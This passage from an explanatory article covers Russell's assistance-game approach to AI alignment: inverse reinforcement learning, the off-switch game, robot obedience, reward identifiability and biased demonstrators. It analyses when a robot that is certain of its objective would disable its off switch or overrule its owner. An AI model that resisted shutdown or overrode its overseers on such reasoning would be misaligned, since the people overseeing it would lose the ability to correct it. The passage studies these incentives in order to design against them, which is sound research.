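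If all three premises hold, a capable machine should infer its objective from people instead of following a fixed one. The premises don't show that IRL is the best way to do this. Russell and colleagues wrote only that IRL "may offer a viable approach", and they mentioned alternatives, including methods inspired by how people acquire ethical values.

### His reasons for optimism and the difficulties he conceded

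Russell gave five reasons for optimism in the Edge essay. There is a great deal of data about human actions and attitudes. Machines can share what they learn about values with each other, to the extent that people have values in common. Companies have a strong economic incentive to solve the problem, since a single robot that cooked a cat could ruin the market for domestic robots. Learning values doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Finally, designers could make a machine very unsure about human values and averse to risk, so that it would talk to people at length and study their history before doing anything serious.

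The economic argument is convincing for mistakes that customers notice and blame on the product, but weaker for mistakes that make money. In his introduction to *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Russell, Rob Wiblin points out that a company may keep running a recommendation algorithm because it is profitable, even though it harms society.

Russell conceded several difficulties. People are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values vary from place to place. He suggested to Quanta that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, though he said this might be difficult. In the Scientific American article, he added that some people are evil and that machines should neither help nor imitate them.

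He also left open how accurately a machine has to understand human values. He hoped to prove that a machine that understood the basics could not be very harmful, even if it never learned some of the details. But he did not know whether this would still hold as machines became more capable, since a better optimiser might turn a small error about values into a large loss. A proof would also have to cover programs that rewrite themselves and machines that can tamper with the mechanism that reports their score.

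### Three principles

Russell later condensed his proposal into three principles for designing AI systems. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* they are, in substance:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The 2016 version in Scientific American referred to human "values" where the book refers to "preferences".

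The first principle excludes a separate rule that the machine should protect itself, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics. A robot that serves its owner already has a reason to stay in working order, because it can't make coffee if it's broken. Russell also told 80,000 Hours that the principle wouldn't always make a machine do what someone asks. People prefer not to become helpless, so a well-designed machine might refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with their children.

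Russell relies on the second principle for safety. A machine that is uncertain of its objective can treat "stop" as evidence that it has misjudged what people want, whereas a machine that is certain has no reason to.

For the third, Russell has in mind a Bayesian process that starts from what books and other records show about people in general and then adjusts to the individual. Someone who presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the money is probably withdrawing cash. If the person then steps back and repeats this in front of a film camera, acting is the better explanation.

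### Why watching is not enough

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that simply ran IRL on its owner and adopted the inferred reward as its own would have two faults. The first is that a robot whose owner wants coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective always to maximise the owner's reward, so that what it learns about coffee only changes how it does so.

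The second is that IRL assumes the owner does the task as if the robot weren't there. An owner who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate for too long. A good teacher would open the cupboard, explain the buttons and let the robot make a few bad cups. This is an inefficient way to make coffee, so an IRL algorithm that assumes efficiency would infer the wrong preferences from it.

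Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the owner and the robot as two players on the same side. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later authors usually call it an assistance game. It keeps the states S and the discount factor γ of a Markov decision process, and changes or adds the following:

- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
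- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, describes what the human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a single reward function that both players share.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At every step both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, although neither is part of the game's definition.

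The game has one human and one robot, and leaves aside what a robot should do for several people who want different things.

### One planner instead of two players

Games in which partners hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for one decision-maker.

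They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "make tea if you prefer tea, and coffee otherwise". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator updates the probability of each θ from what the human did. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a world state and a θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. The players can therefore play optimally using only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, and the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached those beliefs.

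The reduced problem can still be very hard. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules at each step. The solution also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that it might help train people to teach robots.

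### When acting efficiently is a mistake

The same paper proves that a person who acts as if alone can do worse than one who takes the robot into account. In its example, the human first chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then chooses to make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

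Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human acting alone makes two staples. A robot that assumes efficient behaviour concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The robot makes 90 staples because they look best on that estimate. They are really worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50.

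If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the human values the two about equally, and makes 50 of each. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. By the same calculation, mixing is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A human acting alone would mix only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a grid world where some regions gave more reward than others. A simulated teacher controlled the robot for the first half of each trial. The robot then estimated the rewards using maximum entropy IRL, described in the previous section, and acted alone from a random position. An efficient teacher went straight to the best region and stayed there, so the robot learned where that region was and little else. An instructive teacher visited the other good regions too.

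The researchers compared the two teachers on 500 random reward functions with three features and 500 with ten. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, and used two other measures of how far the estimate was from the truth. Instructive teaching did better on all three (p < 0.0001 for each). It worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behaviour, because a robot that assumes pure noise learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that would make the same path optimal.

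No people took part in the experiment, and the instructive teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. Few owners understand their appliances that well. The experiment shows how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but real users may gain much less.

### The off-switch game

The coffee robot in Russell's argument disables its off switch because it is certain of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to analyse what a robot that is uncertain of its objective would do.

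Suppose the robot is considering clearing its owner's desk. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would be pleased, which would be worth 4, and a 30% chance that the mess is really a filing system, in which case clearing it would be worth −6. The robot can do one of three things:

- Disable the switch and clear the desk. This is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
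- Announce the plan and wait, leaving the owner free to switch it off. A rational owner stops the robot exactly when clearing the desk would be bad, so this is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

Waiting is better than the next-best option by 1.8, which is the average harm that the owner's veto prevents. In general, if U is the value of the action to the owner and π(U) is the probability that the owner allows it, the gain from waiting is

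Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the owner is rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

The result depends on the owner's decision being informative. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to go ahead. The result also depends on the robot having some doubt. If it were 99% sure that the owner would be pleased, the gain from waiting would fall from 1.8 to 0.06. If it were completely sure, the gain would be zero, and even a slight chance of the owner making a mistake would make disabling the switch the better choice.

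### What human error does to the result

The paper models the owner's mistakes with the noisy-choice formula, in which the owner allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/λ)), where λ is the noise parameter. The table applies the formula to the desk.

| Noise parameter λ | Owner stops a welcome tidy | Owner allows an unwelcome one | Gain from waiting, robot 70% sure | Gain from waiting, robot 99% sure |
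|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.80 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 1.38 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 0.04 | −1.55 |
| 20 | 45% | 43% | −0.23 | −1.75 |

The less certain robot leaves its off switch working even when its owner is wrong more than a third of the time. The more certain robot disables the switch even when its owner makes fairly few mistakes, because by its estimate wrong vetoes would lose more than right ones would gain.

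A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so the toddler shouldn't be able to shut it off. But a car that is wrongly confident about an adult passenger's wishes would reason the same way.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper separates the two influences:

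Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the owner is to allow an action as it gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if these vetoes were random. The first term is what it gains because they aren't. This gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the owner's choices depend more on how good the action is.

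A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't propose anything useful, so designers can't fix the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell gives the example of Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word. It constantly offered help and always went away when told to, and it became a joke.

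The normal distribution and the noisy-choice formula are convenient rather than realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from what the human communicates. This paper reaches a similar conclusion to the original paper, that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is not fully rational.

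A more serious limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot in their model can get information only from the owner's decision. A real robot might disable the switch, look for information in the papers on the desk and then decide for itself.

### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game models a single decision, but Russell's machine keeps learning and becomes less uncertain as it does. Hadfield-Menell said in the 2018 interview that a system that is open to human control at first should therefore be expected to lose its incentive to remain so over time.

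In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this over many rounds. In each round, a person orders the robot to do something, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates to be best for the person. They measured the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows the order) and how much more reward the person gets than with a robot that always obeys.

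If the robot's model of the person is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot does better than an obedient one. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one. The worse the person's judgement, the more the robot can eventually improve on obedience, although it learns more slowly because the person's orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

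The effect of an error in the robot's model depends on which part of the model is wrong. One robot in the study used no prior and chose the reward that made the person's orders most probable. Misjudging how noisy the person was did not change this robot's actions, because the error rescaled all the estimated rewards by the same factor and left their order unchanged. The same error could change the actions of the Bayesian robot, which is the best one when its model is right, because the assumed noise affects how much weight it gives to its prior.

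Leaving out a feature that the person cares about was much more harmful. Suppose a robot's model includes the price and temperature of drinks but not their caffeine content. When the owner orders an expensive hot coffee in the morning and a cheap hot herbal tea at night, the robot treats the inconsistency as error and starts to overrule the owner. In the simulations, which used ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but eventually did as well as a robot with the right model. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

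They also suggest a way for the robot to detect the problem. A robot with the right features can nearly always find some reward that would make a single order the best one. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something. They had the robot obey its first ten orders whatever they were, and check how many it could explain when it considered each order separately. If the share was too low, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

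The test would reveal a gap in the robot's knowledge, such as not knowing about caffeine, only if the gap made the owner's orders look odd.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers solved only small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal by either player earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

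A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. The method extends AlphaZero, which had mastered chess and Go.

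Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with them. A model that approximated the noisy-choice formula finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while the real people finished 25%. A model that only imitated people was too slow, at 9%. The best one combined imitation with planning and reached 26%. The researchers trained the assistant with this model, then tested it with the same model on new houses:

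| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

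The imitating assistant had only about nine sessions with a human helper to learn from, which weakens the comparison with imitation. The study also gave the players a plan, which the game displayed as a transparent blueprint. It therefore tested whether an assistant can work out a fixed goal that the person knows exactly, but people are seldom so clear about what they want.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models that must decide whether to ask a question or act. In its system, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the trouble of answering. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, where hearing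 from the owner before clearing the desk was worth 1.8.

In a simulated kitchen, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new kinds of user when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt to this, and they asked for very little clarification at higher levels of reasoning effort.

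Language models simulated all the users in these experiments. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it left more than 40% of the kitchen preferences unsatisfied.

There is also a limit to what any efficient method can guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times. In each round, the person acts on a preference that only they can see. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms proven to earn the pair, on average over time, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share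 unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

The guarantee holds even if the person's preferences change from round to round, as long as they don't change in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well. Some existing systems may already violate the restriction by changing their users' preferences. In his summary of *Human Compatible* for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin describes video recommendation algorithms that increase viewing time by making users' political opinions more extreme, because people with strong opinions are easier to predict.

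## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Suppose the owner behaves exactly as the robot's behavioural model assumes, and the robot has learned the owner's whole policy by watching. It still can't work out the owner's reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if the available behaviour could in principle single it out. When a reward function isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind doesn't help. The next section covers the separate problem of people who don't fit the behavioural model.

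### The reward of zero

In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, as in the earlier choice between coffee and tea. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many fitting rewards "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao and colleagues mention another useless answer, a reward that is positive for whatever the demonstrator does in each state and zero for any other action. This reward fits the owner's choice to make coffee, but it only restates that choice without explaining it.

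Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward, under which a person is indifferent between all outcomes. They don't consider this a failure of the method. An indifferent person may happen to act just like a coffee lover, so an algorithm that always recognised indifferent people would have to misjudge some others.

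They also set aside the reward's zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a utility function. (The unit does matter when a machine has to compare one person's gains with another's.)

The noisy-choice model rules out the zero reward, because it predicts that someone with no preferences would choose coffee and tea equally often. But it leaves a less obvious ambiguity.

### Moving reward from one step to another

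Suppose the owner is always either at home or at a café. Drinking a coffee at the café and returning home earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to walk to the café, drink a coffee, go home and start again.

Now give each state a number Φ, which is 1 for the café and 0 for home, and add 0.9Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each step:

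| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drink a coffee and return home | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Return home without a drink | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy hasn't changed, even though someone with the new reward seems to enjoy the walk, get nothing from the coffee and hate leaving without it. From home, a round trip was originally worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is now worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. The additions cancel because the owner gains 0.9Φ on reaching a state and loses Φ one step later, when it counts for only 0.9 as much. Over infinitely many steps, the additions sum to −Φ(starting state), which is the same whatever the owner does.

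Programmers use this technique, called reward shaping, to reward a learning program for early progress. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding differences of this kind never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the decision problem, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a worse policy look best.

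The penalty of 1 for leaving without a drink is a problem for IRL because a robot that has never seen the owner do this has no evidence for the penalty. It might infer a reward of 0.9 for the walk and 0 for everything else, which still makes the owner's behaviour optimal. If the café runs out of coffee, this robot will predict that the owner walks there anyway. With the penalty included, the trip would be worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, as it is under the original reward, so the owner would have no reason to go.

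### How much a policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of a noisy chooser. In their model, the probability of an action depends on the reward f(s, a), on the value V of the states it may lead to, and on the value of the present state:

π(a | s) = exp( [f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ ).

V differs slightly from the value in an ordinary Markov decision process, because it includes a bonus for acting randomly. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the formula in their first theorem, with v in place of V:

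f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

The robot knows everything on the right-hand side except v, and the theorem lets v assign any number to each state. For each choice of v, the formula gives exactly one reward function that has v as its value function and leads to the observed policy.

Suppose the owner, when at home, walks to the café 80% of the time and stays in 20% of the time. At the café, the owner has a coffee on 90% of visits and leaves without one on the other 10%. Let λ be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. Two choices of v give these rewards:

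| Action | v = 0 in both states | v = 2 at the café, 0 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Stay at home | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Drink a coffee and return home | −0.11 | 1.89 |
| Return home without a drink | −2.30 | −0.30 |

Both columns produce the same behaviour. In the first, the owner likes walking more than staying in. In the second, the owner would rather stay in but puts up with the walk to get the coffee.

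The gap between drinking and leaving is about 2.2 in both columns. Both actions lead home, so the owner's choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. Walking leads somewhere different from staying in, so how often the owner walks depends on both how pleasant the walk is and what the owner expects at the end of it, and we can't separate these two influences using the policy alone.

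With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. The café example has four rewards and two observed percentages, which leaves two free numbers. One only adds the same amount to every reward, which is harmless. The other determines whether the owner likes the walk. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds. Behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward only up to shaping and changes to cases that never come up.

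One way to remove the freedom is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. However, the assumption can be false. Drinking and leaving both take the owner from the café to home, so they would be equally likely if the reward ignored actions, but the owner drinks nine times out of ten.

### Watching in a second environment

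Suppose the café closes for repairs, so that the walk now brings the owner back home. Staying in and walking then lead to the same place, and only their immediate rewards matter. An owner with the first set of rewards still walks 80% of the time, while an owner with the second walks about 40%. Observing the owner for a few weeks of mornings would probably be enough to tell which set is right.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the same reward produces the behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, the two policies together usually fix the reward up to an added constant. Each environment on its own allows a whole family of rewards, one for each choice of v, and the true reward has to belong to both families. The theorem requires the two decision problems to be "value-distinguishing". Writing the second problem's quantities with a tilde, this means that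 if

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

then w or w̃ must be constant. In other words, the only change to the reward that could go unnoticed in both environments is adding a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easy to check, and shows that it is necessary as well as sufficient.

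Two environments can meet the condition and still be too similar to be useful. If the owner found the café closed on only one walk in a hundred, the first set of rewards would predict walking 80.0% of the time and the second 79.8%. Telling the two sets of rewards apart reliably would take more than 200,000 observations. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the estimated reward when the two environments barely differ.

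A robot learns much faster if it can choose the environments. In an example from Amin and Singh, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. They might care only about x, or also get a smaller reward from square y on the way. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In another arrangement, the person goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

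If the experimenter can arrange any transitions, Amin and Singh's algorithm needs very few environments. It first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. It then uses gambles to measure every other state against those two, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does, but it measures all the states at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, 27 environments are enough, provided the robot sees the person's full policy in each.

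Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. When they used only one maze, even the best of the many versions they tried misjudged the worth of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

### What counts as a second environment in someone's life?

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can choose from a fixed list of environments. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. Their algorithm first tries every environment, then requests demonstrations in whichever one it estimates will be most informative. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. They assume that the demonstrator has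 the same reward everywhere, and their main analysis also assumes a known amount of noise.

Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to imagine that a learner could influence someone's environment at will. A household robot mostly has to wait for changes to happen, such as the café closing, the coffee machine breaking, or the owner getting a pay rise or moving to another city.

A deadline can also help reveal what someone values. If a taxi is coming in ten minutes, the owner has time for the walk but not for the coffee, so they have little reason to go unless they like the walk. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known end point can identify the reward within a single environment. For this to work, the actions must have varied enough effects, the reward must stay the same over time, and the robot must know how much the person values the final state.

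In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) treat the tasks of an ordinary working day, such as getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues, as the different environments. The robot knows the goal of each task but has to learn the concerns the person brings to all of them, such as health, money and not breaking the law. The robot proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is noticeably bad.

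"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the number of corrections a robot needs is limited even if someone chooses the tasks to make learning as hard as possible. With d unknown numbers in the reward and a tolerance of ε, the number of corrections grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). The robot may never identify the reward, because its tasks may keep being similar, but in that case it can usually copy what the person did before.

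All of this assumes that the person's concerns stay the same, which is much more plausible during a week's café closure than after a move abroad. The closure, though, shows only whether the person likes one particular walk. Moving abroad changes the results of thousands of actions and could show far more, but the person may also make new friends, take up tea and stop caring about things that used to matter.

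The robot may not notice such a change. Suppose the owner used to walk only for the coffee, but got a dog before the café closed and now enjoys walking enough to go 80% of the time. The robot will conclude that the owner was walking for pleasure all along. In this small example, any frequency of walking during the closure fits some unchanging reward. In a larger problem, there may be no single reward that fits both periods, and the robot could then at least detect that something was wrong.

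Different discount factors are even harder to find. The robot would need two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, or one person whose patience changes while everything else stays the same. It would also need to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when they are unknown. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried led to exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a unique reward can still be wrong. With more demonstrators, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

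### When the ambiguity matters

Many uses of a reward function don't require the robot to identify it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that the ambiguity doesn't matter for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A robot at the café deciding whether to order the owner a coffee needs to know only the gap between drinking and leaving, which is about 2.2 under both readings. But a robot that could bring the coffee home has to know whether the owner likes the walk.

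They prove that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned that reward, with the same discount factor. If the demonstrator chooses noisily, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. The robot can therefore choose the best policy, or the better of two poor ones if the best isn't available.

A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward function than one who follows the noisy-choice model. The reward functions that fit perfect behaviour agree on which policies are best, but usually not on how to rank the rest. In the noisy-choice model, the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses, so mistakes give information about that ranking. Mistakes made at a fixed rate, however much reward they lose, would not.

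These guarantees no longer hold when the circumstances change. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right takes a person directly right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right. If both also give the opposite amounts for moving left, and 0 for moving straight up or down, they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, someone with the first reward function goes right and someone with the second goes left.

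The café example has the same weakness. Shaping is safe in any environment with the same discount factor, provided the robot attaches each addition to the right outcome. The extra 0.9 was for arriving at the café. If the robot attaches it to walking instead, the mistake makes no difference as long as the walk always ends at the café, but the robot gets the wrong answer once the walk leads somewhere else.

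A change in the discount factor can also make equivalent rewards differ, even if every addition is attached to the right outcome. Suppose someone can go to a destination directly or through a stop on the way. Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it changes nothing at a discount factor of 0.9, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At 0.89, the stop gains 1, which may be enough to reverse a close decision. Adding 9,000 and subtracting 10,000 also cancels out at 0.9, but at 0.89 the stop gains 100. This is why, as Skalse and Abate find, even a tiny change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave two fitting rewards as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

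These are worst cases, and they rely on rather strange rewards. Few people would want to slip diagonally, or would gain 9,000 from reaching a place and lose 10,000 by leaving it. A Bayesian robot could give such rewards a very low prior probability, and Skalse and Abate discuss limiting the analysis to simple or otherwise likely rewards. But both readings of the café example are simple and plausible, since some people like the walk and others only want the coffee. If the café never closes, the quickest way for the robot to find out which reading is right is to ask the person.

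## Inferring what people want when they make mistakes

Suppose the owner has resolved to stop eating sweets, but on eight evenings out of ten eats some from a jar in the kitchen and regrets it an hour later. A robot that uses the noisy-choice model treats this like the choice between coffee and tea. It calculates from the odds of 4 to 1 that eating sweets is worth 1.39λ more to the owner than leaving them, so it refills the jar.

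Watching for longer makes the problem worse. A Bayesian robot that uses the coffee and tea calculation, with λ = 1, reaches odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference after ten evenings. After a hundred evenings with the same share of lapses, the odds are e⁶⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁶ to 1. The noisy-choice model allows only for random mistakes, so it can't represent a mistake that the owner makes on most evenings.

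Psychologists and economists often explain such lapses by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d hours away counts 1/(1 + kd) times as much as an immediate one. Suppose k is 1, the pleasure of eating the sweets is 4 and the regret an hour later is −6. In the evening, with the jar at hand, eating is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1, so the owner eats. At breakfast, nine hours earlier, the same sweets are worth 4/10 − 6/11 ≈ −0.15, so the owner sincerely plans not to eat them. This reversal can't happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, because there a nine-hour delay shrinks the pleasure and the regret by the same factor.

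A robot that knew about hyperbolic discounting could work out that its owner might want help resisting temptation. But the robot has to assume the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. A robot that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

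### One behaviour, many explanations

Ideally, the robot would work out from the data both what the owner wants and what mistakes the owner makes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The robot sees only the policy that results, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same one:

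| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid sweets | Sensibly, but gives in when the jar is near |
| To do exactly what they do, including eating sweets in the evening | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything they do | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward |
| To eat sweets | As in the first row, but mistakes everything good for bad and everything bad for good |

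Mindermann and Armstrong prove in one line that a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner, which turns rewards into a policy, ignores the reward function and always returns the person's actual policy.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains under a correct behavioural model. With a correct model, a robot that was unsure whether its owner liked walking to the café could learn more when the café closed. But a new environment may not resolve this ambiguity, because all five explanations can also fit whatever the owner does there.

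Acting cautiously can't protect the robot from a large loss either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose. The owner could have that reward function, because the owner's behaviour doesn't rule any out.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

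Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong considered whether this would help, measuring the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has four steps:

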